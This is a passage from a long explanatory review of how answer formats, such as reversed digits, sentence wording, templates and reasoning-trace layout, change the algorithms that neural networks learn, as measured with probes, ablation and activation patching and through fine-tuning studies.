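Speed differs much more when the format changes the wording as well as the order of symbols. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, trained two networks to follow chains of relations in an invented world. A three-hop question names a starting point and three relations to follow in turn, such as the teacher of the brother of someone's neighbour. One network received the questions as arbitrary symbols and the other as English-like sentences.

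Each network had 30 million weights and trained first on questions of up to two hops, then up to three, and so on. It moved to the next stage once it answered more than 95% of a held-out set correctly. The three-hop stage took 70 epochs (rounds of training) with symbols and 13,055 with sentences, about 186 times as many.

The format affected some stages far more than others, and not always in the same direction. The network trained on sentences passed the two-hop stage sooner, at epoch 936 compared with 2,808 for the network trained on symbols. It passed the three-hop stage later, at epoch 13,991 compared with 2,878. That is about five times as many epochs counting from the start of training, but about 190 times as many counting from the two-hop stage (13,055 compared with 70). The next stage took 8 epochs with sentences and 6 with symbols.

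This is weak evidence about any particular feature of the format. Lam-Muir's paper is a single-author preprint that compares one run on each format, so part of the gap could come from the seed. The sentences also differed from the symbols in vocabulary, grammar, length and the order of the relations, all at once. Lam-Muir doesn't claim that the two networks learned the same algorithm, and the experiment doesn't test this.

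### From the order of learning to the algorithm

Two networks can learn skills in the same order and still end up with different algorithms. Plain and reverse networks both learn the thousands digit first, but when they write the tens digit, the plain network has already written the higher digits, while the reverse network has written only the ones digit. They could therefore compute the same carry in different ways without any difference in their learning curves.

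A difference in learning speed doesn't prove that the networks learn different algorithms. One format might make it harder to locate the matching digits, which would delay everything that follows, even if the network then adds them in the same way. The ablations give better evidence about the algorithm because they show which digits a network needs during training, but a trained network may no longer rely on the clues that helped it learn. Zhao and colleagues call their analysis black-box because they measured what the networks got right and when, but did not examine the circuits that produced the answers.

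## Inside the trained network: does a format change leave the same algorithm?

To compare two networks' algorithms directly, researchers have to examine the activations, the numbers each layer produces at each token. They mostly use three methods.

| Method | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| probe | trains a simple classifier to read a quantity from the activations | the quantity is present there | whether the network uses it |
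| ablation | deletes one part's output, or replaces it with an average | the network needs that part | what the part computes |
| activation patching | replaces an activation with one from another input | the answer depends on information held there | whether other parts hold the same information |

For example, a probe might correctly read the carry from the units column at the equals sign of a plain-format sum, even though the network may never use that information.

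Patching can test this. The sum 455+545 = 1000 has a units carry, and 455+544 = 0999 does not. The researcher saves the network's activations at the equals sign for 455+545, then runs the network on 455+544, replacing its activations at the equals sign with the saved ones. If the first digit of the answer changes from 0 to 1, the network uses something in those activations. That something might not be the carry, so the researcher also patches in activations from 455+543, which has no units carry. These should leave the first digit at 0.

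Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, measure the size of such a change by comparing the probabilities of the two answers. For this example, let D = log P(1) − log P(0) for the first answer digit. Then

effect = (D for 455+544 with the patch − D for 455+544) / (D for 455+545 − D for 455+544)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it moved the prediction all the way. Li, Guo and Andreas caution that matching an algorithm's expected results is necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses it.

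### Two ways to add on a circle

The Clock and Pizza networks are trained on addition modulo 59, which has only 3,481 possible questions, so researchers can check every one. Both kinds of network represent a number a as a point on a circle, at the angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa).

The Clock algorithm adds the angles, which requires multiplying coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

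sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Attention can do this multiplication, because it scales the information from one token by an amount that depends on another.

The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, so it doesn't need to multiply them. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

This point lies at half the total angle, so the network has to double the angle to get the sum. If the factor in front is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle, but doubling turns that half turn into a full turn. The result is

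|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b)))

A feed-forward layer can approximate the doubling using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Both algorithms then compare their result with the position of each candidate answer, which gives the two scores described in the first section.

An ordinary clock face, with 30° for each hour, shows the difference:

| Sum | Angles | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the centre | Pizza: doubled angle |
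|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7+6=1 | 210°, 180° | 30° | at 195° | 0.97 | 30° |
| 10+3=1 | 300°, 90° | 30° | at 15° | 0.26 | 30° |
| 10+4=2 | 300°, 120° | 60° | at the centre | 0 | none |

With 59 numbers on a circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks therefore use several circles with different spacings, so a pair far apart on one is closer on another. In the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined most closely, one circle gave 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%.

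They also tested how well each formula predicted this network's scores when it used a single circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation, but the Clock formula still explained about 75%. A good fit for one proposed algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, unless researchers also test the alternatives.

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues devised two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in each of the two input embeddings. If the network uses only their average, the two responses are identical and the measure is 1. *Distance irrelevance* is

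(average spread of the correct answers' scores among pairs with the same gap a−b) / (spread among all pairs)

where spread means standard deviation. It is near 0 if the gap determines the score, as in the Pizza algorithm, and near 1 if the gap makes no difference.

| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza network | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Clock network | 0.33 | 0.85 |

### What switched the algorithm and what did not

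Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from 0, where every token receives equal weight, to 1, where attention works normally. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock. The switch came at a higher attention strength in wider networks, which have more numbers in each embedding. They obtained a Pizza network even at full attention when embeddings were eight times the usual width, though it took several tries.

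They then repeated the experiment with two changes to the input. One added a constant symbol, an equals sign, after the two numbers. The other gave the first and second numbers separate embeddings, so that a 5 in first place and a 5 in second place started training as unrelated symbols. This raised the number of symbols from 59 to 118. Both changes gave results very similar to the originals, with the same two algorithms and the same kind of switch between them. With separate embeddings, training often lined up the two sets of numbers on matching circles.

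This is fairly direct evidence that a format change can leave the choice of algorithm unchanged. But both changes are mild. The answer is a single token, so neither can alter the order in which the network writes digits. Zhong and colleagues also judged the similarity from plots of their two measures, and the plots could hide small shifts.

The main comparison also leaves out many networks. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out their algorithms. A format change could affect how often these other arrangements appear without affecting the balance between Clock and Pizza.

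### A dispute over whether they are different

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They downloaded the two networks Zhong and colleagues had studied, and they trained hundreds more themselves. They then grouped the neurons in the feed-forward layer by the circle each neuron responds to, and examined each group's inputs together.

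In the Pizza network, these inputs formed a flat disc, as the midpoints of pairs of points on a circle should. The Clock network showed the same kind of disc, although it should have shown a circle, since adding angles keeps every result on the edge. Its neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to identify a Pizza network.

The exception was a design without attention that concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them. Its neurons receive the two angles separately, so the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still place this design in the same family because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

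These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because the two teams measured different stages of the computation. The Clock network's final scores depended much less on the gap, and its accuracy on a single circle did not vary with the gap. Both networks may begin with a Pizza-like disc, and the Clock network may later remove most of the gap's effect.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) describes both networks more abstractly. In this account, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining the groups leaves only one number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. The two networks match at this level, despite what the paper calls low-level differences.

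The original description can also be made more detailed. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle doubling by listing the feed-forward layer's outputs for every input. This shows that the layer doubles the angle but not how, and two layers could do it in different ways. Anyone comparing formats therefore has to decide in advance which differences would count as a different algorithm.

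### Finding a carry before writing the lower digits

Sums with several answer digits are a harder case, because a plain-format network has to settle the highest carry first.

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, examined a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers in plain format. It has three attention heads, units that each gather information from other tokens in their own way. To write a middle digit of the answer, the heads divide the work:

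- one head adds the two digits in that column, ignoring carries;
- another checks whether the next lower column produces a carry or adds to exactly 9;
- the third checks whether the column below that produces a carry.

The feed-forward layer then combines these results. Quirke and Barez suggest that it memorises the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations, though they didn't prove this. Ablation supports the division of work between the heads. On sums without carries, removing the head that adds the column's own digits raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

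This method checks only the two columns to the right of a digit for a carry, so it should fail when a carry has to travel further. In 445+555, the carry starts in the units and passes through two columns that each add to 9. For the thousands digit, the network checks the hundreds and tens, neither of which adds to 10 or more on its own, and outputs 0. Working through the method by hand gives 0000 instead of 1000. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the network would do badly on sums like this, then found that it had a high loss on them.

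A network's wrong answers can also be used to correct a description of its algorithm. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a later paper by Quirke, Neo and Barez, says that the one-layer network answers 0901 to 555+446. Checking two columns down for a carry would give 0001, while checking only one gives 0901. On that sum at least, the network seems to have used a simpler method than the one first proposed.

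Quirke and Barez trained a second one-layer network that had to write a plus sign, a constant symbol, before the answer, as in `12345+67890=+080235`. They concluded that the network used essentially the same algorithm, with the same weakness on long carries. They had also changed the seed and the training method, so a different algorithm would have been hard to attribute to the plus sign. Those extra changes matter less because the algorithm stayed essentially the same, but the result still rests on one new network. Quirke, Neo and Barez also report that adding the plus sign had no effect on the algorithm, but they give no figures.

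### Three states for each column

With two or three layers and extra training on long carries, networks can get almost every sum right. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, and 29 of them made fewer than ten mistakes per million questions.

Their explanation gives every column one of three states. A column that adds to 10 or more produces a carry, one that adds to 8 or less does not, and one that adds to 9 is uncertain. The units column receives no carry, so it is never uncertain. The network combines a column's state X with the state Y of the column below it by the rule

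combine(X, Y) = Y if X is uncertain, and X otherwise

In 555+448, the hundreds and tens are both uncertain and the units produce a carry. Combining the hundreds with the tens gives "uncertain", and combining that with the units gives "carry", so the first digit of the answer is 1. The network can do all of this before it writes any of the answer.

An automated search looked for parts that could carry out each step of a proposed algorithm, keeping only those that attended to the right digits and came in a workable order. It found a full set in all 27 of the accurate networks that could add. The networks differed in which heads carried out which steps and in how many backup parts they had. Because the search was designed to find this algorithm's parts, its success is weaker evidence than if it had started without a proposed algorithm.

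Further tests help fill that gap. In a five-digit addition network, Quirke, Neo and Barez kept 48 of the 152 parts and replaced the others' outputs with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random parts. In a harsher test, they kept the original 48 parts but replaced the other outputs with values from different questions, and the network retained 62%. They also patched activations in four networks. Patches that changed only the carry that decided an answer digit changed exactly that digit, and patches that left the carry the same had no such effect.

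The test results didn't fully match the proposed algorithm. In that algorithm, the network resolves every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but probes found the resolved carries later, when the network was about to use them. The delay was two tokens for five- and six-digit sums and three for eight-digit sums.

All the networks in both papers wrote their answers in plain format, so their circuits can't show what reversal changes. A reverse-format network could recover each carry from the digit it has just written, so it could work without the "uncertain" state in the three-state account. If reverse-format networks consistently lacked that state while plain-format networks used it, that would be strong evidence that the two formats lead to different algorithms.

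### Steering a network between two algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas studied the task of keeping track of several objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. They fine-tuned language models on a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, using either three or five objects, and had the models output the order after every step without writing out any working.

Even with a fixed number of layers, a transformer can do this for sequences up to some limit. Two neighbouring rearrangements combine into one, so a network can work in pairs:

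a₁a₂a₃a₄ = (a₁a₂)(a₃a₄)

Each round of pairing doubles the number of steps covered, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm. The other algorithm they found, the parity-associative algorithm, first computes whether the rearrangements amount to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible orders. It then uses a similar pairing method to find the correct order among those that remain.

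Before inspecting any network, the researchers worked out what probes and patching should show for the associative and parity-associative algorithms, and for two others, one that goes step by step and one that handles the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers. Every network they inspected matched one of the first two. In parity-associative networks, a probe could read parity (even or odd) from early layers. In associative networks, it could do so only at the last layer, or not at all. Probes and patching always gave the same classification for a network.

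The associative algorithm also generally worked better on longer sequences. Yet changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a network learned. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they hadn't.

Li, Guo and Andreas could steer the outcome by giving the networks a different task first:

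| First task | Algorithm learned afterwards |
|---|---|
| say whether the total number of swaps is even or odd | parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models |
| predict the next symbol in artificial documents, where certain symbols tend to occur together | associative in every case |
| predict the next symbol in random documents | no change in the usual mix |

For these experiments, they classified networks by their accuracy on sequences of different lengths early in training, without repeating the full inspection.

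These first tasks have different answers from the final task, so they are not format changes. They do show that earlier training can determine which algorithm a network learns, even when the final task and its format stay the same. A structure mark that labels each rearrangement as even or odd might push a network toward the same algorithm as the first of these tasks does, but that is only a guess.

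### Different seeds, different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could check either whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or whether the brackets were properly nested. The string `())(` passes the first test and fails the second, but training included no such strings, so both rules gave the right answer on every training example.

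All the networks scored at least 99% on new strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where counting and checking the nesting give different answers, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The number of layers and the use of weight decay, which discourages large weights, had the most influence on which rule a network learned. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending partly on the random starting weights and data order. Those same random factors could explain a difference between one plain-format network and one reverse-format network.

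A third group of networks, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol. They did not use this rule on familiar strings, where it would often have given the wrong answer. The rule was probably left over from early in training, and the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. Researchers who inspect a network only on ordinary examples could easily miss such a rule.

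Ablation had the same problem. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5 percentage points on average, but had large effects on unfamiliar ones. A network's sensitivity on one kind of string was only weakly correlated with its sensitivity on the other (0.24).

The results also suggest that an attention pattern can accompany a rule without helping to carry it out. Networks whose attention followed the depth of the brackets were more likely to check nesting. Some of these networks had heads that detected places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, and removing their attention patterns damaged the nesting rule, as expected. Others had heads that responded to whether the string ended with too many closing brackets, and removing the patterns in those networks *improved*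 their use of the rule. The ablation affected all heads at once, so it can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

### Several circuits for one network

Researchers may find more than one circuit even in a single trained network. The work of Quirke, Neo and Barez offers a practical counterpart to Sun and Toneva's point that algorithms and circuits do not match one to one.

Researchers mapping networks that both add and subtract tested parts one at a time and missed several heads that deliver the borrow in subtraction. Removing any one of these heads had almost no effect because the others did the same job. Restoring about ten missing parts raised subtraction accuracy to at least 94%. Patching the heads as a group changed the answer digit every time. Testing only single parts would therefore have produced a different circuit from testing groups, even though the network was the same.

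Similarly, two teams examined the same pair of trained networks and gave different accounts of Clock and Pizza. Researchers who find different circuits in plain-format and reverse-format networks therefore have to show that the difference doesn't come from their search method or level of description.

### A test for plain and reverse addition

The following experiment would deal with most of these problems. It uses sums of two three-digit numbers, with answers padded to four digits and dollar signs in both formats:

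- plain: `$432+243=0675$`
- reverse: `$432+243=5760$`

Every token up to the equals sign is in the same position in both formats, so only the order of the answer digits changes. The experimenters would train 20 networks on each format, using the same 20 seeds and the same sums. A handful of networks wouldn't be enough. If they trained only three on each format, and three of the six networks used each algorithm, the algorithms would divide perfectly between the formats one time in ten even if the format had no effect.

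Before inspecting the networks, the experimenters would hypothesize that in both formats a network writes the tens digit using the sum of the two tens digits and the carry from the units. The formats may differ in whether the network gets that carry from the question alone or, in reverse format, from a comparison with the units digit it has just written.

The tests would go as follows:

1. **Does the network use the carry?** Compare 432+243=675 with 437+248=685. Only the second has a carry from the units, and the answers differ only in the tens digit. In either format, the network has therefore written the same digits by the time it reaches the tens. Use probes to find where it holds the carry, then patch in that activation from 437+248 while it works on 432+243. The tens digit should change from 7 to 8. A patch from 431+244, which has no carry and the same answer, should leave it at 7.
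2. **Where does the carry come from?** Give a reverse-format network 432+243 and replace the units digit it has written, 5, with a 4. A network that compares would see that 2+3 is greater than 4, infer a carry and write 8. One that calculates the carry from the question would still write 7. In plain format, change the hundreds digit from 6 to 7 as a control, which shouldn't affect the tens.
3. **Is anything missing?** Keep only the parts that the hypothesis needs and replace the rest with averages, testing parts in groups as well as singly. If accuracy collapses in either format, the hypothesis is incomplete and the experiment can't yet compare the algorithms.
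4. **Does the result hold on difficult sums?** Repeat the tests on long carries such as 445+555, and on sums with digits in columns where they never appeared in training.

The experimenters would repeat all four at several points in training. They would compare the formats after equal amounts of training and again at equal accuracy, so that they didn't mistake a network that learns more slowly for one that learns a different algorithm.

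| Outcome | Learning curves | Patching and changed digits | Mistakes on difficult sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| same algorithm, same speed | formats differ no more than seeds do | same effects throughout training | same kinds |
| same algorithm, different speed | curves separate, then meet | same effects at equal accuracy | same kinds at equal accuracy |
| different algorithm | may be the same or different | effects differ more between formats than between seeds, and further training doesn't remove the gap | different kinds, as the patching results predict |

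For example, suppose that changing the written units digit changed the tens digit in nearly all the reverse-format networks, while the plain-format networks passed the control and calculated the carry from the question. The two groups would count as using different algorithms, because the reverse-format networks would be using an intermediate quantity that the plain-format networks don't have. Lee and colleagues found some evidence for this in their tests with wrong answer digits, but they didn't inspect the activations.

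The result might also be mixed. For example, 16 of the 20 plain-format networks might use the three-state method for long carries, compared with 6 of the 20 reverse-format networks. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 experiments. The format would then affect how likely a network is to learn each algorithm, without determining which one it learns.

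## Fine-tuning pretrained models: templates, answer style and the layout of reasoning

A network that starts from random weights has to learn any method it uses during training. A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal from predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). So if a new format raises such a model's score, the examples may only have taught it which of its existing abilities to use.

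Fine-tuning can change the algorithm a model uses to answer even when it only selects an ability the model already had. Suppose a model can write out the steps to a maths question but usually answers at once. Fine-tuning on worked answers may make it write out the steps every time. One way to check whether the ability was already there is to prompt the original model in several formats, or sample many answers from it, and see whether the better answers appear.

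### The claim that fine-tuning mostly teaches style

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis in *LIMA*. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (the later training that makes it a helpful assistant) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 varied questions with answers written in the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and Bard's 58% of the time. The judges also preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

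A thousand examples can't contain much of the knowledge the model showed, which supports the first half of the hypothesis. The evidence for the second half is weaker. When the team trained a smaller model on unfiltered forum answers instead of filtered ones, its score fell by about half a point on a six-point scale. But the filters had removed both poor answers and answers in the wrong style, so either could explain the drop.

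*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that studies of this kind show only that superficial methods work to some degree, without measuring how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have used three kinds of evidence: a model can adapt from few examples, by changing few weights, or from a good prompt alone. These don't obviously measure the same thing, and "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats" have no agreed definitions. The paper proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

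Mathematics is a stricter test because its answers are right or wrong. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. In these solutions, R1 works through an approach, checks it and sometimes goes back. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

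Fine-tuning may have produced the 40-point gain by making the model use more reliably what it could already do, rather than by giving it a new capability. The team also let the original model attempt each problem several times and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. On a set of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned model's single attempt did about as well as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the original. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved fewer than 10% of these problems even with eight attempts, gained little from the same kind of training.

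Although the weights may have changed little, the computation behind each answer changed a lot, so it would be misleading to call the change superficial. In a related experiment with 4,618 training solutions, the average AIME answer grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. Written steps extend the serial computation a transformer can do, so a model that writes 19 times as much before it answers can run procedures that would not fit in its short answers.

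### Rewriting the answers and keeping the questions

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) comes closer to changing the form alone. In its method, ReAlign, people specify a preferred layout for each type of task, and GPT-3.5 rewrites the existing training answers to match. The layout for maths has a short analysis, numbered steps, an explanation and a final result.

The rewritten answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, were two and a half times as long as the originals. To check whether length explained the gain, the researchers also had GPT-3.5 write detailed explanations without the layout.

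| Training answers | Average length in tokens | LLaMA-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 131 | 46.8% | 61.3% |
| detailed explanation, no set layout | 342 | 48.6% | 53.4% |
| reformatted | 328 | 56.6% | 68.2% |
| reformatted, words and calculations kept apart | – | 55.6% | 62.1% |
| reformatted, special marks around equations | – | 57.0% | 63.6% |

GPT-3.5 also wrote the explanations, which were slightly longer than the reformatted answers, yet they helped far less and made Mistral worse. So neither length nor the use of GPT-3.5 is enough to explain the gain. The Mistral results are less certain, because another table in the paper gives different figures, 57.6% for the original answers and 62.5% for the reformatted ones.

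The scoring may account for part of the difference. It took the last number in each response as the answer, and a layout that ends with a clear result makes that number more likely to be the right one. The rewriting also adds steps and explanation, so it changes the scratchpad as well as the layout.

The paper cites the last two rows to conclude that formats closer to human habits work better. That holds for Mistral, but the marks around equations made LLaMA slightly more accurate. Models with different pretraining can evidently respond differently to the same marks.

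A small number of examples was enough to teach much of the new style. In a general set of 52,000 instructions, rewriting 5% of the answers gave 67% of the improvement that came from rewriting 30%. This fits the hypothesis in *LIMA*, though the measure of improvement was a general rating of answer quality, which depends partly on style.

### Locking onto an output format

A model can also learn a format too well. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every training answer was "True" or "False".

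They then tested the model on trivia questions, with a worked example in each prompt to show what kind of answer was wanted. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German. By the end of fine-tuning, its scores had dropped to nearly zero on six of eight other tasks. The remaining two tasks used the same kind of answer as the training task.

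To find out when the model learned the format, the researchers shuffled the training labels. A shuffled example still shows that the answer must be "True" or "False", but gives no information about which is correct. They compared the gradients (the directions in which training pushes the weights) for the real and shuffled labels using

cosine similarity = (g · g_format) / (|g| × |g_format|)

where g is the gradient for the real labels and g_format the gradient for the shuffled ones. A value of 1 means that both push in the same direction. The value was close to 1 at the start and about 0.2 after 400 steps. Early training therefore taught almost nothing except the output format, and the relation between the sentences mattered only later.

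This suggested a remedy, called ProMoT. In the first stage, the researchers froze the model and trained only a "soft prompt", a short series of adjustable embeddings placed before the input. In the second, they froze the soft prompt and trained the model with it in place. The soft prompt had already absorbed most of the format, which left less of it for the model's own weights to learn. They removed the soft prompt when using the model for other tasks.

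| Model | Sentence task | Trivia questions | Summaries of news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 47.7 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ProMoT, soft prompt removed for other tasks | 92.8 | 17.6 | 7.0 |

The first two score columns give the percentage correct, and the last measures overlap with a reference summary. Training the soft prompt and the model together didn't work, so the benefit came from learning the format first, in a separate step.

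Learning the sentence task clearly didn't require the model to lose its other abilities. Ordinary fine-tuning may have damaged those abilities, or it may have left them intact but hidden by the habit of answering "True". ProMoT can't show which happened, because it prevents the loss instead of reversing it.

### One judgement in three formats

Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared three ways for a model with about 400 million weights to label a user's prompt as safe or unsafe. The model could choose between the two labels through a new output layer, write the word "safe" or "unsafe", or write the word followed by a one-sentence reason.

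They tried each format with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here about a fiftieth as many. The results are averages over 15 seeds, or nine for the versions with a reason, and weight safe and unsafe prompts equally.

| Format of the answer | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| new output layer | 78.0% | 80.8% |
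| one word | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| one word, then a reason | 82.7% | 82.6% |

Switching from an output layer to a written word made less difference than the study could reliably detect. Adding a reason raised LoRA's accuracy by 4.0 points and removed its disadvantage. The team had predicted the opposite because writing a whole sentence seemed harder to learn with few adjustable weights.

The model writes the reason after its verdict, so the reason can't affect the verdict when the model is in use. Unlike a scratchpad, the reason can help only by giving the model extra targets during training.

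To find out what it was about these targets that mattered, the team replaced the reasons in the LoRA training data:

| What follows the verdict in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nothing | 78.7% |
| the same fixed sentence every time | 78.2% |
| a reason written for any other prompt | 80.3% |
| a reason written for another prompt with the same label | 81.1% |
| the reason written for this prompt | 82.7% |

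Like a constant symbol, the fixed sentence was the same in every example. It was as long as an average reason but gave no benefit. The model learned it within a few hundred steps, and after that the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. Mismatched reasons kept about half of the gain, even though they were unrelated to the prompt. They remained unpredictable throughout training, and Alderete and colleagues suggest that LoRA may benefit from this continuing signal.

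The correct reasons change more than the format, because a model about twenty times larger wrote them after seeing the right label, so they add information that the bare labels lack. The size of the gain is also uncertain. LoRA trained on the bare word scored 1.67 points higher at half the learning rate, but the team didn't retrain the version with reasons at that rate. If the lower rate would not have improved that version too, the gain is closer to 2.3 points.

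### Wrong digits and shuffled steps

A long reasoning trace can be varied in more ways than a one-word answer. Li, Cao and colleagues took 4,618 correct maths solutions, damaged them in different ways and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. Each model's score is its average over four sets of maths problems.

| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| none (the original model) | 56.7% |
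| correct | 66.3% |
| solutions that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| all phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits random | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| 100% of steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
| 100% of steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5% |

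Training on solutions that were all wrong kept two thirds of the gain, while shuffling all the steps removed all of the gain. The team concludes that the structure of a solution matters much more than the content of its steps.

The row with 2.7% doesn't fit that summary, because randomising every digit did far more damage than any change to the structure and destroyed abilities the model had before. Simple arithmetic suggests why 70% was tolerable and 100% was not. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so the correct digit is still the best prediction. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model learns to write numbers at random. The experiment with partly random digits may therefore show that training can average out errors, not that content is unimportant.

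Small differences between the rows mean little. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to the AIME score. Removing a fifth of the "wait" phrases seemed to do more harm than removing half (62.3% compared with 65.9%), presumably by chance.

The shuffling result is large enough to hold despite this, and the models' answers help to explain it. Over 92% of the answers from models trained on shuffled solutions opened with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. The models also referred to calculations they had never made. Each step in an ordered solution follows from earlier ones, so training teaches the model to continue an argument. Random shuffling removes that dependence. Unlike reversing digits, it can't be undone by a rule, so the shuffled solution is a different training target rather than a re-encoding of the original.

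### Traces that belong to another problem

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Semantics* that a trace about the wrong problem can still be useful. This would be surprising if the order of steps matters because later steps use earlier ones. They trained models with half a billion weights from scratch, so their results concern the abilities a model forms during training rather than which existing abilities fine-tuning selects.

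The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included the working of A*, a standard search algorithm that always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of moves from the start to cell n, and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance from n to the goal. The trace records each cell that the algorithm adds to its list or finishes with, along with its g and h values. A program can therefore check every line of a trace the model writes, which is rarely possible with reasoning in English.

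Models trained with correct traces did much better than models trained on paths alone, but they often reached a correct path after an invalid trace. The researchers then paired each maze with a search trace from a different maze. Models trained on these swapped traces performed about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on kinds of maze that weren't in the training data.

This seems to contradict the 44.5% that Li, Cao and colleagues measured after inserting steps from other problems, but the experiments differ in two ways. They mixed steps from many solutions, so each trace lost its internal order, whereas a swapped maze trace is still a complete and orderly search. Their model also began with useful abilities that bad examples could spoil. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on whole solutions swapped between maths problems would help show which difference matters.

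In the maze experiment, a model trained on swapped traces can't learn from them to record the costs for the maze it has to solve, so it must find the path in some other way, perhaps using the extra tokens as room to compute. A model trained on correct traces may do the same, or it may use the numbers it writes. The two models' equal accuracy is consistent with either possibility. Changing a number in the trace and checking whether the path changes would help to distinguish them, much as changing a written digit does for addition.

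*State over Tokens* (2025) offers a way to think about such results. A transformer's only memory from one token to the next is the text so far, so the written tokens carry the state of the computation forward. They can do this even if they don't form a valid argument when read as English. On this view, a format matters if it changes what the model can store and retrieve, and much of the wording is optional.

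*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing every token from the working except numbers and symbols had little effect on performance. The researchers then replaced each whole number with a single special token that stored its value. This worked better than ordinary working for multiplying two five-digit numbers, but worse on another type of problem, where the tokens had to store larger numbers. It therefore seems that the form of an intermediate result can vary fairly freely as long as the model can still recover the value.

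### Structure and meaning in code

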